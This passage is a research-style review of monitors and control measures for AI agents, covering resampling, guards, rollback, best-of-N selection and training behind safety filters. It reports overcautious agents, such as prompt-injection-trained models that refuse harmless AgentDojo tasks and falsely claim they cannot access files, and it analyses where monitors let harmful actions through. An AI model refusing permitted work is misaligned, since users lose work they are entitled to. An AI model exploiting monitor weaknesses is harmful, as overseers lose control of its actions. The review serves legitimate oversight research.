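Overall, the agents treated 91.3% of the announced faults as a problem, compared with 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly, so some of their apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms. A language model judged whether an agent had noticed a fault based on what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it counted as having missed it.

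The measure of recovery in the last column is noisy because agents choose partly at random. Two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The 60.4% after a wrong value is too close to that baseline to count as evidence of harm, and so are the results for timeouts and renamed arguments. Only a missing tool clearly made agents less likely to reach the usual final state.

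This experiment does not show that silent edits are harmless, because the call did what the agent wanted and only the returned value was wrong. After a silent edit, the returned value may look right while the files are wrong. An agent that misreads a number may only pass it on to the user, which does not affect the final state, but an agent that wrongly believes it has corrected `settings.json` leaves the wrong value in the file.

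An instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected made no difference in the two Claude models that received it. They treated 60.6% of wrong values as a problem without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Checking is even less likely to reveal a silent edit if the tool returns only "File written", since nothing in that output is wrong and the agent would have to open the file to find the edit.

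Models that reason at length before they act were no better protected against faults than their ordinary counterparts. They treated 9.3 percentage points fewer faults as a problem and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but reached the usual final state about equally often.

### Overriding a trained drone policy

Control engineers have long used filters that replace a program's unsafe actions. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested one on simulated delivery drones. Every second, a program trained by reinforcement learning decided whether a drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed to keep it at least 100 meters from others. The researchers gave the program misleading positions and speeds, like those that faulty or manipulated satellite navigation might produce.

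Researchers compared two filters that both worked out the most dangerous traffic consistent with the readings. The action filter overrode the program's choice if it broke a safety rule. The observation filter showed the program this worst-case traffic and let it choose its own action. Averaged over different levels of navigation error, the observation filter cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. The action filter made no measurable difference.

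The action filter's rule scores each situation. For two drones flying straight at each other, *d* meters apart and closing at *c* meters per second, the score is

*h* = *d*² − 100² − α*dc*,

where α sets how much weight the rule gives to the closing speed. The filter accepts an action if the predicted score one second later is at least 0.8 times the current one.

Suppose two drones are 400 meters apart and closing at 20 meters per second, so they have 15 seconds before they come too close. If both hold their speed, then with α = 1 the score falls from 142,000 to 126,800, which is still above the limit of 113,600. With α = 20, it falls from −10,000 to −17,600, which is below the limit of −8,000, so the filter makes the drone slow down at once. But the program may have planned to slow down later, or may have learned that the other drone usually gives way.

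Raising α made the action filter less effective. At α = 20, it did no better than no filter, and Zongo and Wei describe it in their text as worse. They argue that strong corrections disrupted action sequences the program had learned for resolving conflicts over many seconds, because the rule looked only one second ahead.

Zongo and Wei did not test this explanation separately, and one of their results fits it poorly. In its most cautious setting, the filter overrode nearly every decision when the navigation signals were good, yet near-collisions were about as frequent as without it. If broken sequences were very dangerous, the drones should have had more near-collisions. The overrides may have prevented about as many as they caused, or broken sequences may be less dangerous than Zongo and Wei suppose.

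The comparison with language models is loose. The drone program reads the current traffic and its own previous action, so an override adds very little unfamiliar input. Any harm would come from interrupting its plan, whereas a language model also has to continue from the record of the edit. But a language model can read why a monitor changed its action and adjust its plan. Near-collisions measure how well both the drone program and the filter do their jobs, while a monitor that protects a user's files has a different goal from the agent fixing the build.

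For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent of the observation filter would be to point out a danger it had missed, such as the notes in `build`, and let it choose again. But the drone filter deliberately exaggerated the danger, and a harness that did the same would put false information in the agent's history. With perfect navigation signals, the drones had eight near-collisions in 100 episodes with the observation filter and two without it. The exaggeration may have caused the increase, although a difference this small could be chance.

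## Resampling an action

The agent writes the replacement itself, so resampling only changes which of its proposals are carried out. How much this changes the agent's usual behavior depends on how many of its proposals the monitor would accept.

### How far resampling moves the agent

Let π(*a*) be the probability that the agent proposes action *a* from its current history, and let α be the combined probability of all the proposals that the monitor accepts. If the harness keeps drawing until a proposal passes, each acceptable action runs with probability

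*q*(*a*) = π(*a*)/α,

and the other actions never run. Suppose the agent fixing the build would propose `rm -rf build` 90% of the time, list the directory 6%, compile into a new directory 3% and ask the user 1%. If the monitor rejects only the deletion, α is 0.1, and the other three actions run 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Their odds relative to one another stay the same.

Total variation distance and KL divergence are two common measures of how far *q* is from π. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that *q* and π give to any one event. The difference is largest for the event that an unacceptable action runs, which has probability 1 − α under π and 0 under *q*, so the distance is 1 − α. KL divergence is the average of ln(*q*(*a*)/π(*a*)) over actions drawn from *q*. These are all acceptable actions, for which the ratio is 1/α, so the divergence is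 −ln α.

| Intervention | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling, α = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Resampling, α = 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| An edit the agent would never write | 1 | Infinite |

An edit runs a particular action *b* with certainty, so its divergence is −ln π(*b*), which is infinite if π(*b*) is zero. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so the divergence is usually large but finite. If the model gives *b* a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7.

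No other way of avoiding the rejected actions stays closer to the agent's own behavior, as measured by this divergence. If *r* is any other rule that never runs them, then KL(*r*, π) = KL(*r*, *q*) − ln α, and KL(*r*, *q*) cannot be negative. The order of the arguments matters. KL(*q*, π) measures how unlikely the recorded actions were for this agent, but KL(π, *q*) is infinite whenever the monitor rejects anything, because the agent can no longer take some actions it might have chosen.

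If the monitor resamples only one step, 1 − α is also the probability that it intervenes. As with any intervention, the agent's chance of success can change by at most this probability. For α = 0.1, the limit is 90 percentage points, so an agent whose acceptable proposals are its worst ones can fail badly even when it wrote all the text in its history.

The calculation assumes that the harness resamples the agent's reasoning along with the action. If it keeps reasoning that argues for the deletion and resamples only the command, the new command may not fit the text before it. This mismatch probably matters, because models ignored resampled sentences less often than any other kind in the experiments with inserted reasoning.

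### When the harness stops trying

A harness can resample an action only a limited number of times. If it allows *n* independent attempts, each with probability α of passing, the chance that none passes is (1 − α)*ⁿ*. With three attempts, this is 0.1% for α = 0.9 but 73% for α = 0.1. For α = 0.1, it takes 29 attempts to bring the chance below 5%.

Some harnesses run the last proposal even if the monitor rejected it. The total variation distance from the agent's usual behavior is then (1 − α) − (1 − α)*ⁿ*, which is only 0.17 for α = 0.1 and three attempts. The agent's behavior barely changes, but the monitor prevents very little, because a rejected action still runs 73% of the time. Ending the run after the last rejection prevents the harm but abandons the task. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes an option between these two for agents that sell goods in simulated negotiations.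 A seller can revise a rejected offer once, and if the revision is also rejected, it makes no offer in that round. The two guards tested rejected 46% and 69% of first drafts, so α can be far below 0.9 in practice.

The attempts may not be independent either. An agent that always picks its most probable action, as in Gumaan's free runs, proposes the same action on every retry. Even when the agent samples at random, α differs between situations. A monitor that rejects a third of all proposals can reject a third at every step, so that a few retries nearly always succeed. But if it rejects every proposal at a third of the steps and none at the others, retries achieve nothing.

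*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) found that retries helped much less than independent draws would in one test, where a Llama 3.1 model had to choose a suitable tool from a list that included misleading ones. The estimated upper bound on its success rate was 50% with one attempt and 57% with a plain retry. Two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would have given 75%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that after a wrong first choice, the second attempt succeeded only about one time in seven. Removing the rejected tool from the list raised the bound to 63%.

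### Resampling silently or giving a reason

Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Agent-Editing World Model*, 2026) tested silent resampling directly. They trained a judge to label each proposed step as critical, exploratory or "noisy", meaning unlikely to help. The agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answered questions by searching the web (BrowseComp), did command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and built software projects from scratch (Doc2Repo). The judge labeled 65% of the agent's proposed steps noisy on BrowseComp and 34% on the other two. The table shows scores in percent, averaged over three runs.

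| What happened to a noisy proposal | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran as usual, with no judge | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| The agent silently drew another | 36.2 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| The agent drew another after reading a hint | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| The judge wrote a replacement | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

The harness drew a new proposal only once and ran it without checking it. If α were the same at every step, this would have cut noisy steps in the search tasks from 65% to 42%, yet the agent did worse. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the drop of nearly five points is unlikely to be chance. The three-point gain on Terminal-Bench could be chance, since it has only 89 tasks.

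The judge may have caused the drop. It agreed with the reference labels on only 65% of search decisions in a separate test, and it had learned from the runs of stronger models, so it may have rejected steps that a weaker agent needed. Unfamiliar text cannot explain the drop, because the agent had written everything in its record.

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different model family than the agent, both judged the steps and wrote the replacements, scores rose by 3.5 to 8.6 points over no intervention. When the agent's own model did both jobs, scores fell by 1.6 points on BrowseComp and 6.4 on Terminal-Bench, but rose by 1.6 on Doc2Repo. In this trial, the quality of the judgments and replacements mattered more than whether the agent had written the text.

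If the agent is given a reason for the rejection, its next proposal is conditioned on that reason, so the rescaled policy *q* no longer describes how it acts. A useful reason can raise α. With three attempts and α = 0.1, resampling without a reason fails 73% of the time. If a reason raised α to 0.6 for the second and third attempts, the failure rate would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14%. The blocking experiment by Sankar and colleagues offers some evidence that reasons help, since a small Qwen model made 1.9 blocked calls per refused action without a reason and 1.4 with one.

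*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested retries with feedback on 45 computer tasks, each with a safe solution and a tempting unsafe one. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that should be kept. A guard based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action proposed by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. When the guard refused an action, it explained why, and the agent proposed another from the same state. The run ended after three refused proposals in one state.

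| Outcome | No guard | Guard with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Task done safely | 28 | 28 |
| Task done unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Run ended after three refusals | – | 2 |

The number of safe successes stayed the same because the guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success and ended one run that had previously succeeded. It also ended another unsafe run. The guard therefore reduced the agent's competence very little, but it also prevented very little harm. It had correctly classified only half of the actions from runs of these tasks, so the trial shows more about the effect of a weak guard than about the effect of giving reasons.

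Giving the agent a reason for a rejection can also reveal something it should not know. In the negotiation test, the feedback to a seller had to leave out the buyer's price limit, which a full explanation might have disclosed. Silent resampling avoids this. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) offers a way to find out why a reason seems to help. It compares plain resampling with retries that include feedback from a different failure. If the mismatched feedback helped as much as the right feedback, the agent would not be benefiting from the content of the reason.

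### Undoing the step but keeping the lesson

A harness can also remove a failed attempt from the agent's history and keep only what the agent should learn from it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this after actions have run. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent checks the run from time to time. If the run has gone wrong, the system restores both the environment and the history to an earlier step. It then adds a short memory to the agent's instructions, with facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed.

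The memory leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. If an agent found a key in a drawer, the memory can record that the key was there, but not that the agent is carrying it.

The researchers tested the two parts separately with DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

| What the system did | Tasks solved | Average steps |
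|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.9% | – |
| Kept a lesson without undoing anything | 70.5% | 36.5 |
| Undid steps without keeping a lesson | 69.4% | 46.7 |
| Undid steps and kept a lesson | 76.8% | 42.4 |

The gain from each part alone was small enough to be due to chance, but together they gained 9 points. Without a lesson, the system also rolled back more often (1.3 times per task instead of 0.9), probably because the agent repeated some of its mistakes. An older rollback method, GA-Rollback, undid steps about three times per task and solved only 53.5% of tasks. Frequent undoing can therefore do harm, as it did in the rollback trial by Vasudev and colleagues.

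A monitor that checks actions before they run has no damage to undo, but it could use the same kind of memory. It could remove the rejected `rm -rf build` from the history, add a note that `notes.md` is the user's only copy, and have the agent propose an action again. The agent would then know about the file without seeing a refused command in its history.

### Choosing among several proposals

A harness can also draw several proposals at once and run the best one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored the proposals at each step. As the number of proposals rose from one to nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on TauBench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 49.8% to 54.3%.

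*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent's success depends heavily on what chooses among its proposed actions. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter model called TMAX-9B, solved 50.0% of command-line tasks when it always ran its first proposal. The table shows the percentage solved when a verifier chose from several proposals.

| How the verifier chose | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
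|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B picked from the whole list | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| TMAX-9B compared candidates in pairs | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| TMAX-9B compared pairs after training on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol picked from the whole list | 64.6 | 68.0 |

In the last column, the harness discarded seven of every eight proposals and left no trace of them, yet the agent solved up to 18 points more tasks. Discarding proposals therefore does not in itself make an agent less competent. But extra candidates helped little when the verifier was weak. Pairwise comparison helped, but comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 verifier calls per step, while picking from the list takes one.

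Picking the best of *N* proposals also stays fairly close to the agent's own behavior. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the *N* draws, so its probability rises by a factor of at most *N* and the KL divergence is at most ln *N*. For eight candidates, this limit is 2.08, slightly less than the divergence for a monitor that rejects 90% of proposals.

### When rejecting and redrawing pays off

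Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied a simpler case in which one model, the solver, answers a question and another, the verifier, accepts or rejects the answer. They define

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the solver is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, then

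precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For *p* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, precision is 82% and the gain is 22 points. If *f* equals *t*, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect actions at the same rate, so the gain is zero. If *f* is larger than *t*, the gain is negative.

The researchers intended this as an estimate of what unlimited resampling would achieve, and tested it with up to ten attempts. Across 144 pairs of models, those with a higher verifier gain also tended to gain more from resampling. Models gained least from checking their own answers, because they tended to accept their own mistakes. Models from a different family were better checkers. Kang and colleagues likewise found gains of only 0 to 5.6 points when agents compared their own proposals two at a time.

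Verifier gain can greatly overstate the benefit of resampling when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver always gets one question right and gets another right once in a thousand attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Across both questions, precision is 90% and accuracy is 50%, so the verifier gain is 40 points. But on the hard question, the first answer the verifier accepts is wrong about 99% of the time, so even unlimited resampling raises overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. Resampling would likewise help little at a step where an agent almost never proposes a good action.

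### Choosing for low suspicion

These verifiers chose the actions most likely to complete the task, whereas a safety monitor chooses actions that look harmless, even though they may be too cautious or useless. Kang and colleagues warn that their results measure task completion and do not establish that the chosen commands are safe. Such results also do not show that choosing safe commands would help an agent complete its task.

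A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. At one step, the agent fixing the build has four possible proposals.

| Proposal | Probability | Chance of fixing the build afterwards | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything in `build`, including the notes | 50% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Delete everything except the notes | 20% | 80% | 0.5 |
| List the directory | 25% | 80% | 0.1 |
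| Give up and tell the user so | 5% | 0% | 0 |

Giving up is the least suspicious option, but it is also the only one that cannot fix the build. The outcome depends on how the monitor uses its scores.

| Rule | Build fixed | Notes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first proposal | 76% | 50% |
| Reject scores above 0.8 and redraw until one passes | 72% | 0% |
| Draw eight and run the least suspicious | 53% | 0.4% |
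| Draw eight, discard scores above 0.8 and run the most useful of the rest | 79% | 0% |

The second rule protects the notes but loses 4 points. Verifier gain explains this loss if every proposal other than giving up counts as "correct". The monitor accepts every proposal to give up but only 45 of every 95 productive ones, so the productive share falls from 95% of all proposals to 90% of accepted ones.

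The third rule does much worse because the agent gives up whenever any of the eight draws proposes giving up, which happens 34% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes this worse, the opposite of what Kwok and colleagues found when choosing for quality. The risk also compounds over several steps. An agent with a 5% chance of proposing to give up at each of ten steps gets through all ten 60% of the time when it runs its first proposals, but less than 2% of the time when the monitor picks the least suspicious of eight.

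The fourth rule uses suspicion only to exclude proposals. A verifier, which the example assumes judges usefulness perfectly, then chooses among the rest. This rule does better than having no monitor, because the verifier almost never picks giving up. But it relies heavily on the monitor's exclusions. Because the verifier considers only usefulness, it would rate the full deletion as highly as the safe one, and might well choose the full deletion if the monitor failed to exclude it.

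## Training the agent with the monitor in place

If agents do worse after an intervention because the text is unfamiliar, training them with the monitor in place should reduce or eliminate this side effect, because they would often see refusals during training.

If refusals still impair an agent's later work after it has seen thousands of them in training, unfamiliarity cannot be the main cause. If they no longer impair it, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may simply have learned the monitor's rules.

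A proper test needs two copies of an agent that train on the same tasks for the same length of time, one with the monitor and one without. Each copy then does new tasks both with and without the monitor. The invented numbers below illustrate possible results.

| | Tasks solved without the monitor | Tasks solved with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the monitor | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
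| Trained with the monitor | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Practice has reduced the loss by 10 points. To find out why, researchers could give both copies a monitor that enforces new rules but words its refusals in the same way. If the second copy again loses only 5 points, it has become used to refusals in general, but if it loses 15, it had learned only the old rules. No study of language-model agents seems to have made this comparison, so the evidence comes from robots and from kinds of training that resemble interventions.

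### The filter as part of the environment

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a program can learn behind a safety filter without losing anything in the long run. Their filter edits actions silently. When the program proposes action *a* in state *s*, the action that runs is

φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* if *a* is safe, and otherwise a safe action that the filter picks.

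An action counts as safe if the agent can still avoid every failure after taking it. The agent is not told about the filter, which becomes part of the environment it learns in.

A program that proposes only safe actions earns the same reward with the filter as without it, because the filter doesn't change those actions. The best score with the filter on is therefore at least as high as the best safe program's score, and it can't be higher because only safe actions run when the filter is on. If training gets within ε of the best score with the filter on, the program is also within ε of the best safe program's score, as long as the same filter stays on.

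Several of the assumptions fail for language-model agents.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a language-model agent? |
|---|---|
| The filter changes every unsafe action and no others | No: monitors miss some harmful actions and raise false alarms |
| The filter, the environment and the reward stay the same over time | Often not: developers update monitors, and users change their rules |
| The program sees the full current state before each action | No: the agent reads a history, which may not match the files |
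| Training starts where failure is still avoidable | Usually, if the agent trains in a sandbox |
| Training comes close to the best possible program | Nobody can guarantee this |

Silent edits do no harm in the theorem because, under the third assumption, the program sees the true state at its next step and so never acts on a false record. If a monitor silently changed a coding agent's deletion, however, the agent would have to list the directory to find out what happened.

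If a filter raises false alarms but always replaces the harmless actions in the same way, ideal training still finds the best program among those the filter allows. This removes the side effect, but the false alarms can still limit performance directly, because the task may need an action that the filter never lets through.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated the consequences of each action before allowing it, and the car had no accidents in training. Another used a neural network to estimate the danger and did not prevent every accident. With either filter, the car's final scores were at least as high as those of cars trained without one. These results show that a car can learn well with a filter in place, but they do not show how much worse it would have done if the filter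 had been added only after training. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that programs that do not take a filter into account can keep proposing the same unsafe actions, and the repeated corrections then make the machine oscillate.

### When different proposals earn the same reward

A filter can also hide the agent's mistakes from the training process. Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 10. Proposed speeds of 12 and 50 produce the same movement and the same reward, so training gives the robot no reason to prefer 12 to 50. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They prove that a perfect estimate of each proposal's value would be flat in the direction that the filter corrects. An imperfect estimate may happen to have a slope there, which the robot could follow.

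The usual remedy is to penalize the robot for each correction, for example by *w*(*u* − min(*u*, 10))², where *u* is the speed it proposes and 10 is the limit. With *w* = 0.01, the penalty is 0.04 for a proposal of 12 and 16 for a proposal of 50, so the robot learns to propose speeds closer to the limit. However, it is then learning to avoid corrections as well as to do its task.

Aliasing does little harm while the filter is on but can cause serious failures if the filter is removed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a filter prevented collisions. They then removed the filter and tested each training method over 300 episodes.

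| How the robots learned behind the filter | Episodes with a collision after its removal | Robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| From the rewards for their own proposals | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| The same, with penalties for corrections and for approaching obstacles | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Only from the actions that actually ran | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| From the actions that ran, plus the filter's answers in dangerous situations | 0.0% | 93.4% |

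The robots in the first row had come to depend on the filter for safety, although they still reached their goals without it. Penalties more than halved the collisions but made the robots nearly useless, because every route through the crowded arena passed close to something.

Learning only from the executed actions avoids aliasing, because the robot never receives credit for a proposal that did not run. Robots trained this way still had some collisions, because the filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data and they had never learned how to get out of them. The researchers therefore invented dangerous situations and trained the robots to copy the filter's responses. This also eliminated collisions for robots that otherwise learned from their own proposals, but it made the robots more cautious, and they sometimes waited instead of reaching their goals.

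A coding agent could develop the same dependence. Suppose a monitor silently edits every `rm -rf build` during training so that it doesn't delete the user's notes in `notes.md`. The careless command then leaves the same files as a careful one and earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to check for the notes. If the monitor refuses the command instead, the agent loses a step, which gives it some reason to avoid commands that get refused. But it loses the same single step whether the command would have deleted one temporary file or the whole project.

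### Learning from corrected runs

Some developers already train language-model agents on corrections to their own runs. Li and colleagues used DAgger training, in which a teacher took some of the turns, and it beat plain imitation by four to six percentage points on software bugs. Their agents practiced continuing from histories that another model had partly written, much as an agent does after a monitor edits its actions. The training raised the untrained models' success rates by 16 points for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one. Reinforcement learning on the agents' own runs, without a teacher, raised success by only about half a point, though it used far fewer tasks.

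Lauffer and colleagues had the student model start each run and a stronger model take over at a random point, then kept only the shared runs that fixed the bug. Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training. It reached 36.0% after training on 3,000 runs by the stronger model alone, and 40.0% after training on 961 shared runs and 2,000 of the stronger model's.

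That gain depended on training the student to write only the stronger model's turns. When the student was also trained to write its own earlier turns, its score fell to 31.8%, almost back to where it started, even though every run had ended in success. Leaving in the few runs with long repetitions, under 4% of the total, lowered the score to 36.4%. A developer who trains an agent on monitored runs should therefore keep refused actions in the history without rewarding the agent for writing them. Including the student's own turns made no difference for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter student.

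In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the training more like a monitor's intervention. A reviewing model read the student's runs and marked the wrong actions. The researchers left each wrong action in the history, added a notice that it was wrong, and trained the student to explain the mistake and then give a better action. They did this with four models, on customer service and online shopping tasks. The table shows the average success rate over the eight combinations of model and task type.

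| Training on the student's wrong actions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Mistake removed, better action as the target | 51.2% |
| Mistake and notice kept, better action as the target | 52.5% |
| Mistake and notice kept, explanation as the target | 57.4% |
| Mistake and notice kept, explanation and better action as the target | 59.5% |

Keeping the mistake and the notice in the history added only 1.3 points, nearly all from one of the four models. Learning to explain the mistake added much more, so these agents seem to have gained mainly from understanding what was wrong rather than from getting used to such histories. The explanations also had to be well informed. The reviewer could see information about the correct solution, and without it the three smaller students' success rate on the customer service tasks was 7.5 points lower.

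In all three studies, the researchers tested the agents without interference. The gains therefore show that corrections are useful training data, but not that the agents became better at working under a monitor.

### Practice with refused calls

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer support agent on real refusal messages. The agent's harness refuses a third identical tool call and tells the agent it has already made that call. In about 5% to 7% of cases, the agent, which had learned from a stronger model's runs, kept repeating a call that had returned nothing, even after the refusal.

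The researchers took runs in which the first call had returned nothing and inserted two identical calls, answering the second with the harness's exact refusal. They trained the agent on what came next but not on the repeated calls. In one version it learned to end the exchange after the refusal, and in another it learned to carry on as the stronger model had.

| What the agent learned to do after the refusal | Share of such examples | Answers with unsupported claims or broken rules | Outcomes that addressed the customer's need |
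|---|---|---|---|
| End the exchange | 2% | 27.2% | 77.8% |
| End the exchange | 5% | 19.5% | 78.3% |
| Carry on with the task | 5% | 23.4% | 79.1% |

Agents that had more practice with refusals gave fewer faulty answers, but addressed the customer's need about as often. Stoianov and colleagues give no results for an agent without this practice and do not report how often the trained agents still repeated refused calls, so the experiment cannot show whether practice stopped agents from repeating them. Sankar and colleagues found that adding reasons to refusals can reduce repeated calls without any training.

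### When training makes the agent refuse

Safety training can also make an agent less competent even when no monitor interrupts it. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work. The models had a limit of ten steps and no outside monitor, so the refusals came from the models themselves, often before they had read any tool output. The harness treated each refusal as an error and let the model try again.

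| Model | Defense training | First step refused | First step not a valid action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
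| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

In one example, the task was to find a quarterly report in a documents folder. The untrained Llama model listed the folder and finished in two steps. The version with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for this, and kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

Li and Zhao argue that the models had learned to react to superficial signs of an attack, and that early failures then trapped them in loops of refusal and retry. But Llama with StruQ often recovered from early failures. It failed at the first step in 77.3% of tasks but completed 80.4%, so it must have recovered in at least 57.7% of all tasks.

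Failure at the first step also cannot explain most of the collapse of Mistral with SecAlign, which began with a valid action in 53.6% of tasks but completed only 1.0%. The researchers had added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, which may have triggered later refusals. The completion rates may also overstate how well all the models did. Every uncompleted task reached the step limit, so no run ended early with a wrong result. This suggests that a task counted as "completed" whenever the model declared itself finished, whether or not the result was right.

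These models had practiced telling harmless text from attacks but had not practiced continuing a task after an interruption, so their failure does not refute the prediction about practice. Meta SecAlign shows that defense training need not ruin an agent. It scored only one point below a base model, although that model differed slightly from the one it was trained from. A developer can adjust or switch off a monitor that refuses too much, but an agent that has learned to refuse too much needs retraining.
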